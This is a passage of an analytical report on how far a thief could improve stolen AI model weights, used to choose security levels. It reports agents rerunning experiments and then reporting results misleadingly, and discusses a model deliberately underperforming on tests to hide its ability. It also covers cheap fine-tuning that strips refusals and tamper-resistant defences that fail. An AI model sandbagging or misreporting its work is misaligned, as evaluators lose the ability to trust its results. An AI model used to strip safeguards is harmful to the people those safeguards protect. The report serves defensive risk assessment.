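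A single budget for all thieves will therefore be wrong for some of them. Suppose $3 million of work would bring a model up to a capability threshold. A company that assumes $1 million for everyone will conclude that no thief could make the model dangerous, and may settle for SL3. But the attackers most likely to get past SL3 are states, which can easily afford $3 million. A company that assumes $10 million for everyone makes the opposite mistake if the main danger is amateurs getting help with weapons that states already have. It would be guarding against improvements that those amateurs can't pay for.

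It is better to estimate the model's potential separately for each class of attacker, then choose protection that stops those who could reach the threshold. The company also has to ask how much the theft would add to what each attacker could do anyway. Otherwise almost every model would need SL5, because an attacker with $1 billion can make nearly any model dangerous. An attacker that rich may not need to steal a model, since they could train a GPT-4 from scratch. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (years of work by a single chip), and the last row of the table comes to more than 40,000.

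### Hardware, skill, data and time

RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens makes sense for machines that serve many users at once, but even to run one copy, a thief must fit the whole model into the memory of a group of connected chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists Amazon's price for such a server as $47.757 an hour. Two would cost about $2,300 a day, or $840,000 a year, so a hacker with $10,000 could run them for just over four days.

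Buying 16 chips would cost $400,000 to $560,000, excluding servers, at the prices in Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Compressing the weights reduces the memory they need but usually lowers quality somewhat, while full fine-tuning can take several times as much memory as running the model. Newer chips have more memory but cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in late November. Even a thief with enough money may struggle to find chips, since SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip.

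Skilled engineers are expensive too. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, values an engineer's time at $150 an hour. At that rate, five engineers working for six months, or about 5,000 hours, would cost $750,000. A criminal group with $1 million would have $250,000 left for computing, and it would still have to find engineers willing to work on a stolen model.

Expert data can be just as costly. If a specialist took an hour to write each training example, 2,400 examples would cost $360,000 at the same rate. Some data also has to come from the physical world. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists collecting data from real-world experiments among the possible limits on AI progress, and a thief can't replace a laboratory by renting more computing.

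Money can't always shorten the work. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 by putting extra post-training into a smaller model because it lacked some of the data, and either the time or the computing for experiments, to do the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5. OpenAI was spending billions of dollars a year on research computing. A thief has no competitors forcing a release date, but will seldom have OpenAI's staff or computers. The budget therefore needs a time limit as well as a sum. A company that assumes a thief has $10 million and two weeks will learn little about what a patient one could do in a year.

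### AI agents as the thief's engineers

AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, could greatly reduce the cost of labor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception and flattery. They did not try to add dangerous abilities, but much of the engineering is similar, since both tasks involve choosing a method and data, training the model, scoring the result and trying again.

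For each behavior, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people for seven of the ten behaviors. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to submit an idea and no chance to refine it, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. That unfairness would not matter to a thief, who only needs a method that works. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full search took at most $960 of agent time plus about 75 chip-hours. The total was probably less than $2,000, excluding the cost of scoring.

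Chen and colleagues then tried a much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, to correct all ten behaviors. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, so no specialist had to spend an hour on each one. If a slightly weaker model can do this work, a thief who steals a leading model may be able to use it to do the engineering needed to improve it.

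Agents do much worse when they have to invent a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 chip-hours each to devise a new post-training technique. They compared the results with a recent technique from human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results misleadingly. A thief who can't check such work could pay for a useless model and believe it had improved.

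A thief can also copy published techniques instead of inventing new ones, but copying proved difficult too. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the human researchers' paper, it still fell short of the original result. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had evidently learned about the technique during training, did better but also fell short.

The two experiments are compatible, because Chen and colleagues gave their agents clear scores, short training runs and a large literature to draw on, whereas Owen and Bye asked for something new that took longer to test. Agents are therefore likely to help a thief most where a computer can quickly check success. They are probably more useful for improving a model's hacking than its help with biological weapons, since software can check whether an attack on a test system worked, but a pathogen ultimately has to be tested in a laboratory.

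METR has tried to estimate the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become a better buy than agents. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, to cut the training time by 1%. In tests published in July 2026, agents had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant gains. Computing for experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup was inefficient. Cheap labor may therefore save a thief less than the hourly rates suggest.

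On this evidence, agents make the biggest difference to thieves who could never have hired an engineer. But these results will soon be out of date. PostTrainBench gives an agent an untuned model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 (about $27 at October's price). Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that scores rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 in roughly six months. Both models are now well behind the best. The Decoder has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working on its own from a fairly vague instruction, post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model.

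A company setting a budget today should assume that agents can do the routine engineering wherever progress is easy to measure. For the criminal group with $1 million, replacing all 5,000 hours of human work with agents at $4 an hour would cut labor costs from $750,000 to $20,000, leaving almost four times as much for computing. This is close to the best case for the thief, because an agent's hour is not equivalent to an engineer's. Where progress is hard to measure, the company should still count engineers' full wages.

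### When post-training becomes real training

Epoch AI estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computing in initial training as in post-training. Anthropic's 1% clause therefore allowed for a thief who spent about as much on post-training as a typical developer did.

This changed around September 2024, when companies found much better ways to use post-training to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut the first run tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million for the first run and $2 million for post-training could now be made with $20 million and the same $2 million. For someone who already had an older model, spending $2 million on the new post-training could improve it as much as a tenfold increase in the first run. The size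 of the effect depends on the test, and Epoch AI had limited data.

Developers responded by spending far more on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computing used for post-training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the computing used for the first run, it would reach 10% after four months and equal the first run after eight. Epoch AI expected growth to slow within a year or so, because post-training would by then take up a large part of the training budget.

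A thief who steals a finished model now gets its post-training for free, and spending another $2 million on the same kind of training may add little. An unfinished version may score poorly in tests because it has not yet had tens of millions of dollars' worth of post-training. Most thieves could not afford to finish that training in the same way, but a state might. A company that sets one security level for both versions therefore has to decide which thief it is worried about.

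The word "post-training" therefore no longer separates cheap improvements from expensive ones. A company can't assume that a thief could afford all post-training, or that only developers could afford any large training effort, so it has to estimate the cost of each improvement. Epoch AI points out that when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether a developer should include the cost of training the large model in the cost of the small one. For a thief, the company should count only what the thief would have to pay, which excludes training the large model because somebody else has already paid for it.

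## Testing what fine-tuning adds

Of the ways to improve a stolen model, fine-tuning is the easiest for a company to try in advance. The company already has the weights and the computers, and its engineers are better at fine-tuning than almost any thief. It can spend the thief's assumed budget on training a copy of the model and then test the copy. Interpreting the result takes more care. A higher score may mean that training stopped the model from refusing, which uncovers ability it already had, or that training taught it something new.

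A tester can tell these apart by scoring three versions of the model on the same test. Call the released model's score C0, the score of a version that no longer refuses C1, and the score of a version that has also had training in the dangerous subject C2. Then

C2 − C0 = (C1 − C0) + (C2 − C1).

The first bracket measures ability uncovered, and the second measures ability added. Suppose the scores are 5, 40 and 45, and the capability threshold is 42. Fine-tuning has raised the score by 40 points, but 35 of them reflect ability the model already had. Only the last 5 points come from improving the model, and they take it over the threshold. The company should treat 40 as the model's current capability, because refusals barely slow down someone who has the weights.

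All three versions need the same tools. If only the last one can search the web, the tester will attribute any gains from searching to the training.

Fine-tuning can uncover almost all of a model's capability or none of it, depending on how much the model's refusals hide. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, so there was nothing to uncover. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, so its hacking score is unknown rather than low.

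### The price of removing refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on ten examples got a model to answer arbitrary harmful questions. Models were much weaker then, but later work supports the finding. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards survive fine-tuning, cites several studies in which a few harmful examples were enough, and others in which harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards by accident.

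The best recent figure for the cost of altering a model's weights comes from GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, both from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analyzed the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that Anthropic spent about 2,200 chip-hours, or $4,400, on the most thorough technique, which was altering the weights. This cut refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, without lowering scores on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team with practice would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200.

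The $4,400 is within the $10,000 budget that RAND gives the professional but opportunistic attacker whom SL2 should stop, and the $1,200 is only slightly more than the $1,000 it gives the lone amateur. Many people won't have to pay even that, because one person can do the work and share the result. Vonk notes that modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, and CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

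Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors' open models are unsafe. But the modified copies are public, and NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government, also concludes that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. A company should therefore do as Anthropic did in 2023 and not count refusals as protection when it chooses a security level, no matter who it thinks might steal the model.

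### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little more training would not change this.

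The hypothetical attacker in the test had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of extra post-training but lacked the expertise and computing to build such a model from scratch. In RAND's terms, that is the budget of a crime syndicate or an ordinary state operation, so the test provides little evidence about a top-priority effort by a leading state.

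The seven-figure budget was generous for a model this small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.8 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could buy about 17% of that computing, while Anthropic's old 1% clause would have allowed less than $60,000. At the top of the range, the attacker could pay for the whole original run, so mainly a lack of expertise, data and money for failed experiments would stop them from training their own gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues give the seven-figure sum as what an attacker could spend, not as the cost of the runs in their study.

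The researchers relied mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI had used the same software to train its own reasoning models. An initial round of training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's scores on general benchmarks. The researchers then trained one version for biology on a mix of public, expert-written and synthetic data, and gave it a web browser. They trained another for cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions, and gave it a browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer).

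#### Biology

Biology scores rose substantially on many of the tests. The biggest gain was on long written questions about biological threats, where the released model scored about zero because it always refused, and the trained version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. This gain is also the most misleading, because a model that refuses everything will score much higher as soon as it starts to answer.

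The trained version still did worse than experts on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, although the researchers had added data to address this weakness. One test used 52 procedures that scientists with PhDs had carried out themselves and that are not available online. Every model scored below 36.4%, the score that the top fifth of the 12 experts reached.

Wallace and colleagues compared the trained gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test in OpenAI's own set and lower on all the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average, with the trained gpt-oss 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. Other open models already scored at or near the level of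 the unmodified gpt-oss on most tests.

The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending the refusals and to the browser. In the terms used above, C1 − C0 was large and C2 − C1 was small, and part of C2 − C1 came from the browser. Heavy spending on biology training itself seems to have added little.

#### Cybersecurity

Fine-tuning improved the cyber results even less. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser did not help either. The trained model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found useful information with it in only 4%.

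The harder tests were five simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored zero without hints, but the two documents disagree about the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while the model card reports that no model solved any network even with them.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on a stronger OpenAI model's successful solutions, having it choose among several possible next steps, and letting it retry. None of these added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area.

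### How far to trust the result

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on laboratory procedures and a new test, and it tried better scaffolding in cybersecurity. It turned down a proposal to use that scaffolding across all the tests because it expected little further gain. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. This was a useful check, but they did not repeat the experiment.

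The comparison with other open models is uneven because OpenAI did not fine-tune them or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. They wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what was already available. Underestimating the other models overstates that addition, so the error is on the safe side.

Errors in the absolute scores matter more to a company choosing a security level, and most of them make the model look less capable than it could be. The training sets were small and patchy. The hacking puzzles, for instance, covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic, and earlier research had found that more elaborate scaffolding, with one AI agent handing jobs to others, could raise scores. The researchers also did not train the model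 on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error several points wide.

So the study is good evidence that a skilled team with plenty of computing power could not cheaply make gpt-oss much more dangerous in 2025. It is weaker evidence that nobody could, and gpt-oss is now far behind the best models.

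### Is there anything cheap left to gain?

Wallace and colleagues explain the flat cyber scores by noting that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and work through long tasks. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging how long commands would take, making mistakes with its tools, ignoring hints and giving up too early. Training on a few hundred hacking puzzles would not fix these problems if a much larger training effort had not.

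If that is true in general, it helps companies, because a finished model would already have most of the cheap improvements and a thief would have to spend heavily to improve it further.

Untuned models fit the explanation well because training can improve them a lot. On PostTrainBench, where agents train an untuned model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, reports 39.8% for GLM-5.3, with one change to the checks against cheating. Both agents had ten hours and about $27 of computing, so better training choices added about 30 points. A thief who steals a model before its post-training should expect far larger gains than OpenAI got from fine-tuning gpt-oss.

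Fine-tuning can also cheaply add what a developer left out of the original training. Evo 2 is a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viral sequences from its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral sequences made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. Better prediction is far from a usable weapon, and Evo 2 isn't a chatbot. But the result shows that "heavily trained" is too crude a description, because a model can be heavily trained overall and still have an obvious gap.

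GLM-5.3 fits the explanation least well. It shares a base model with its predecessor, which was already a finished model with plenty of post-training. *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to further post-training.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
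| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Building attacks, out of 869 tasks | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Long general tasks on a computer | 4.6% | 28.3% |

The improvement took less than three months, from GLM-5.2's release in June 2026 to GLM-5.3's in mid-August. Anyone who judged the danger of GLM-5.2's weights by its June scores would have badly underestimated what a capable company could do with them by the end of the summer.

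The model's cyber ability was partly the result of deliberate training, though Z.ai's card calls it "emergent" and says that it grew faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practice finding flaws in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also describes deliberate training to find flaws, but adds that the model's skill at exploiting them went beyond what Z.ai had intended. Most of the work was expanding an existing training method to a larger and more varied set of tasks, including long software engineering jobs. Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the practice environments because its staff could not make enough of them.

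This suggests a different reading of the gpt-oss result, which is that the model might have improved more with longer, more varied tasks. OpenAI's researchers trained it on 264 narrow puzzles, then found that most of its remaining failures came from general weaknesses in how it worked. Z.ai trained its model on long, varied tasks, and the scores for general computer work and for building attacks rose together. The comparison can't settle the question, since the models differ in size, are a year apart, and were given different tests.

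GLM-5.3 also does not show that the improvement was cheap. The card gives no cost, and a company with its own researchers, computers and training software is a much stronger attacker than a gang with $1 million. Z.ai may also have restarted from the shared base model, which someone who stole only the finished weights would not have.

Neither PostTrainBench nor Evo 2 shows a small training run greatly improving a finished, heavily trained language model, so the explanation still holds for thieves with small budgets and narrow data, but not for a thief who can pay for another full round of post-training. A modest fine-tuning test may therefore be enough when the thief is a criminal group. When the thief is a state, the company should look at what its own next round of post-training achieves. The company will run that round anyway, and it is the best available forecast of what a state could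 do with the current weights.

### Worst-case tests in 2026

Later tests of open models have mostly gone no further than removing refusals. The American company Thinking Machines released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after what it describes as a fine-tuning study to elicit their worst-case capabilities. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons knowledge and hacking. The post reports that these versions gave no new help compared with existing open models, but it doesn't include the scores.

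That measures C1 but not C2, even though Thinking Machines cites OpenAI's study as a way to find the limit of a model's capabilities. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release and found no meaningful increase in risk. One of them, FAR.AI, tested it for weapons and cybersecurity risks. These results support the company's decision to release the models, since similar ones were already available, but they would be weak support for guarding a more capable model lightly.

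Government testers have done less to modify the models they test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, as released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI says it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly because it did not tailor its methods to them. Better prompts and tools may add only slightly to the models' scores, but another round of training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. NIST tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only against prompts meant to get around refusals.

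None of these tests includes a version of the model trained to be more dangerous, so OpenAI's 2025 study remains the better example for a company to copy with a wider range of tasks.

### Lowering potential at the source

A company might also build a model that is harder to improve. A thief with a given budget would then get less capability from the stolen weights, so the model's potential would be lower and it could in principle need less protection.

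**Data filtering** removes dangerous material from the text before the first training run, so that the model never learns it. Thinking Machines thinks this could work for biology because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific findings in particular documents, which a model can't easily infer. As early evidence, it cites *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), which trained models from scratch with and without text on biology that could be misused. The filtered models did just as well on general tests and much worse on a proxy test for knowledge of biological threats. The filtered models also resisted relearning that knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

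A step is one adjustment of the weights, and ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) found that 16 steps could undo leading methods for making a model forget what it has learned. Leaving the material out of training evidently works much better than trying to erase it afterward.

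The number of steps is a poor guide to cost, though. Each step here covered about 30,000 tokens, far fewer than a step in a large training run. Training takes roughly six computing operations per parameter (one number in the weights) for every token. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had about 7 billion parameters, so training on 300 million tokens would take roughly 1.2 × 10^19 operations. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about nine hours, for less than $25.

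The same calculation gives a cost of about $140 for GLM-5.3, a larger model that uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token. Even if the thief's setup were five times less efficient, the training would still cost less than the lone amateur's $1,000. The filtered models may well remain resistant beyond 300 million tokens, where the published results end. The thief would also have to find about 225 million words of suitable text, which could be harder than renting the chips. Still, resisting $140 worth of training is not enough reason to lower a model's security from SL4 to SL3.

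Partial filtering may do very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had kept the full amount, and found similar biology scores once neither model refused. They suggest that a thief might gain little by training the model on the missing text. They may be right, but a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset, so the finding is weak evidence about models that never saw the material at all.

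Filtering can also fail in ways that more training steps would not reveal. The data company Scale and several research groups found that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biology models, and that common techniques can recover it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a thief can supply it by connecting the model to a search tool. In cybersecurity, it's hard to see what a company would filter, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing it.

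**Tamper-resistant training** is meant to keep later fine-tuning from removing a finished model's safeguards. Its record is worse. Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes in how an attacker fine-tunes could break defenses that had looked durable. Newer defenses have the same problem. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues argue in *One Step to the Side* (2026) that defenses against malicious fine-tuning fail once the attacker adapts to them. Thieves can keep adapting their attacks because they have the model file.

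A company that wants credit for either method should attack its own model with the full budget of the thief it is guarding against. Suppose a gang with $1 million could raise an unfiltered model to 75 points, against a threshold of 70. If a filtered version stays at 60 after the company spends $1 million trying to restore the missing knowledge, the company has a reasonable case for lighter protection against that gang. The case would not extend to a state with $10 million, or to hacking. The company also has to filter the data before the first training run, so it must commit to filtering long before it knows what the model can do.

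### Signs that the test was too weak

If a fine-tuning test finds no improvement, the model may have little potential, or the testers may have done a poor job. Several things help to tell which.

Testers should check whether the model still refuses. Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 refused 2% to 12% of harmful requests, which could hide some ability on a test with few questions. A low refusal rate isn't enough either, because the training may have damaged the model. *Illusory Safety* describes a version of DeepSeek R1 fine-tuned until it refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, higher than the paper's other versions. Reading its answers showed that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that their quality had fallen badly. Testers should also compare general scores before and after training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and read a sample of the answers.

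The scores during training matter as much as the final one. If they were still climbing when the money ran out, the result is a lower bound and the company should extend the run. If they rose and then fell, the best version came earlier. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents software that tracks a model throughout fine-tuning for a similar reason, since most tests measure it only at the start and the end.

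Some tests can't show improvement. Every model scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks before and after training, and a model that had become twice as good at the early stages of an attack would have done the same. Partial credit for completed steps would have been more informative, but scores that include it can't be compared directly with scores that count only complete attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of Anthropic's 410 attempts, or 12%. Vonk explains that CAISI gave the same model 61.1% by counting partial success and taking the best of three tries. A company that sets its threshold on one scale and reports results on the other could be wrong by a factor of five.

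Poor training data is harder to spot from the scores. The testers can compare the skills in the data with those the dangerous task requires, and look at why the model fails. If it mostly runs out of time or misuses its tools, as gpt-oss did, more subject training is unlikely to help, and the testers should work on those problems instead. They should also compare what they spent with what the thief could spend. A company that assumes a thief has $1 million but stops after spending $20,000 has not measured how much that thief could improve the model.

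The most troubling possibility is that a model recognizes a test and deliberately answers badly to hide what it can do. Reinforcement learning might not correct this, because it can only strengthen good attempts that the model makes. Testers should suspect this if a model does well on harmless tasks but much worse on dangerous ones that need the same skills, or if a few worked examples suddenly improve its performance by a lot. They can also check their own methods. One team trains a copy of the model to conceal an ability it is known to have, and another team, which doesn't know what to look for, tries to bring it back. If the second team fails, a low score from the same methods on the real model is very weak evidence about what a thief would find.

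## Testing what tools, scaffolding and extra computing add

A thief can improve a stolen model's performance without changing its weights. Scaffolding can supply tools, or split a long job into parts and give each part to a fresh copy of the model. Better prompts, such as ones that include a few solved examples, also help. The thief can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, or run it on the same problem many times and keep whichever answer passes a check.

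A thief pays for fine-tuning once, and the improved model then costs about as much to run as the original. Many of the methods in this section cost little or nothing to set up but use more computing on every task. A company testing them therefore needs to measure both the cost per task and the rise in score.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Five extra points on a math test may reflect a much bigger improvement than five extra points on a coding test. To compare methods that help with different things, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the computing used in training would have to grow to give the same improvement:

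compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C,

where C is the computing that went into training the model, and C′ is the computing it would take to train a model that scores as well without the added tool or technique.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing to train a model that scores 50 on some test, and a search tool raises the score to 60. Without the tool, a model would need $500 million of training to score 60, so the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 500/100, or 5. If teaching the model to use the tool costs 0.1% of the original training, a thief with $100,000 can get an improvement that would otherwise take another $400 million.

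Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results for more than a dozen methods. Epoch AI, which took part in the work, puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant tests. The one-time cost was often below 0.1% of the original training and never more than about 10%. In most cases the model cost no more to run afterward, but sometimes the running cost rose about a hundredfold, and for one method in the survey it rose 200-fold. Four of the methods show the range:

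| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
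| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of these figures are lower limits because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. When a small model with tools beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, they could conclude only that the gain was more than 20-fold. They had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern. They also left out the cost of labor. More training tends to improve a model at everything, while a calculator improves only its arithmetic, so a 20-fold gain on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computing.

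Even so, the figures show how much a company can miss by leaving out a simple method. Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer was also measured in training compute, and the company later admitted that some of its tests had not let the model reason step by step. On a test where step-by-step reasoning helps as much as a ninefold increase in training compute, that omission alone would have hidden a gain larger than the buffer.

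The survey is now mainly of historical interest because recent models already reason at length, so a thief can't gain that benefit again. Later studies mostly report scores and dollar costs instead of compute-equivalent gains, which is more useful to a company planning for a thief with a particular budget.

### Improving a hacking agent for $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that a very small budget can matter. It considers an attacker who has eight H100-hours of computing, which cost the researchers less than $36, and who cannot consult an expert, use a stronger model or search the web. The attacker starts with an open coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in an existing hacking scaffold. The main test was 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students, in which the agent has to find hidden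 text. Before any improvement, the agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt of up to 20 steps.

Wei and colleagues tried five improvements:

- starting the puzzle again after a failure
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its own instructions after each failure
- having the model redesign the workflow it follows
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts

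Only the fine-tuning changed the weights. It used just 33 successful attempts on a separate set of practice puzzles, and the resulting model did better on the test puzzles too.

Revising the instructions was the best method within the budget. It raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to about 81%, or from 21 puzzles to 29.

Most of that gain came from having more attempts. The average number of unsolved puzzles fell from 16.2 to 6.7 over ten rounds of revised instructions, and from 15.1 to 7.3 over ten plain retries. By the end, revising the instructions solved less than one more puzzle out of 36 than retrying alone. The baseline allowed one attempt per puzzle, while the improved score counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. That comparison is fair for an attacker who can retry without limit, but it overstates the gain for anyone who gets only one chance.

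An attacker with only one attempt had worse options. Allowing more than about 40 steps brought no further gain. Fine-tuning, including the final test, took 7.1 of the eight hours, which left little for anything else. The improvements also don't simply add up. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model for longer, it did better on first attempts at the practice puzzles but worse over many attempts, because its answers had become less varied.

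The agent also did much worse on harder puzzles. Wei and colleagues tested it on 200 from a university competition, and it failed an average of 194.9 when each attempt could last 10 steps. Tripling the limit to 30 steps reduced that to 193.2. On the high school puzzles, the same change cut failures from 18.7 to 15.1. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) found a similarly small gain with another small model on puzzles from the same university competition, where a second attempt raised the success rate from 2% to 3%.

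The study shows that a company can badly underestimate a model by testing it only once on tasks it can nearly do, but not that spending $36 makes a weak model dangerous.

### Why retrying helps with some tasks and not others

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of solving the task at least once, but more attempts don't help with a task it can never solve. A model that scores 10% on average may have a 10% chance on every task, or it may always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. Ten attempts would raise the score to 65% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second. Testers should therefore record how often the model solves each task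 as well as the average, which can't distinguish the two cases.

The thief also has to know which attempt succeeded. In hacking this is usually easy, because the attacker can see whether they got into the system. Wei and colleagues point out that hacking also pays well enough to justify a lot of computing. But a thief who asks the model ten times how to fix a failed laboratory procedure still has to test the answers, which takes materials and possibly weeks.

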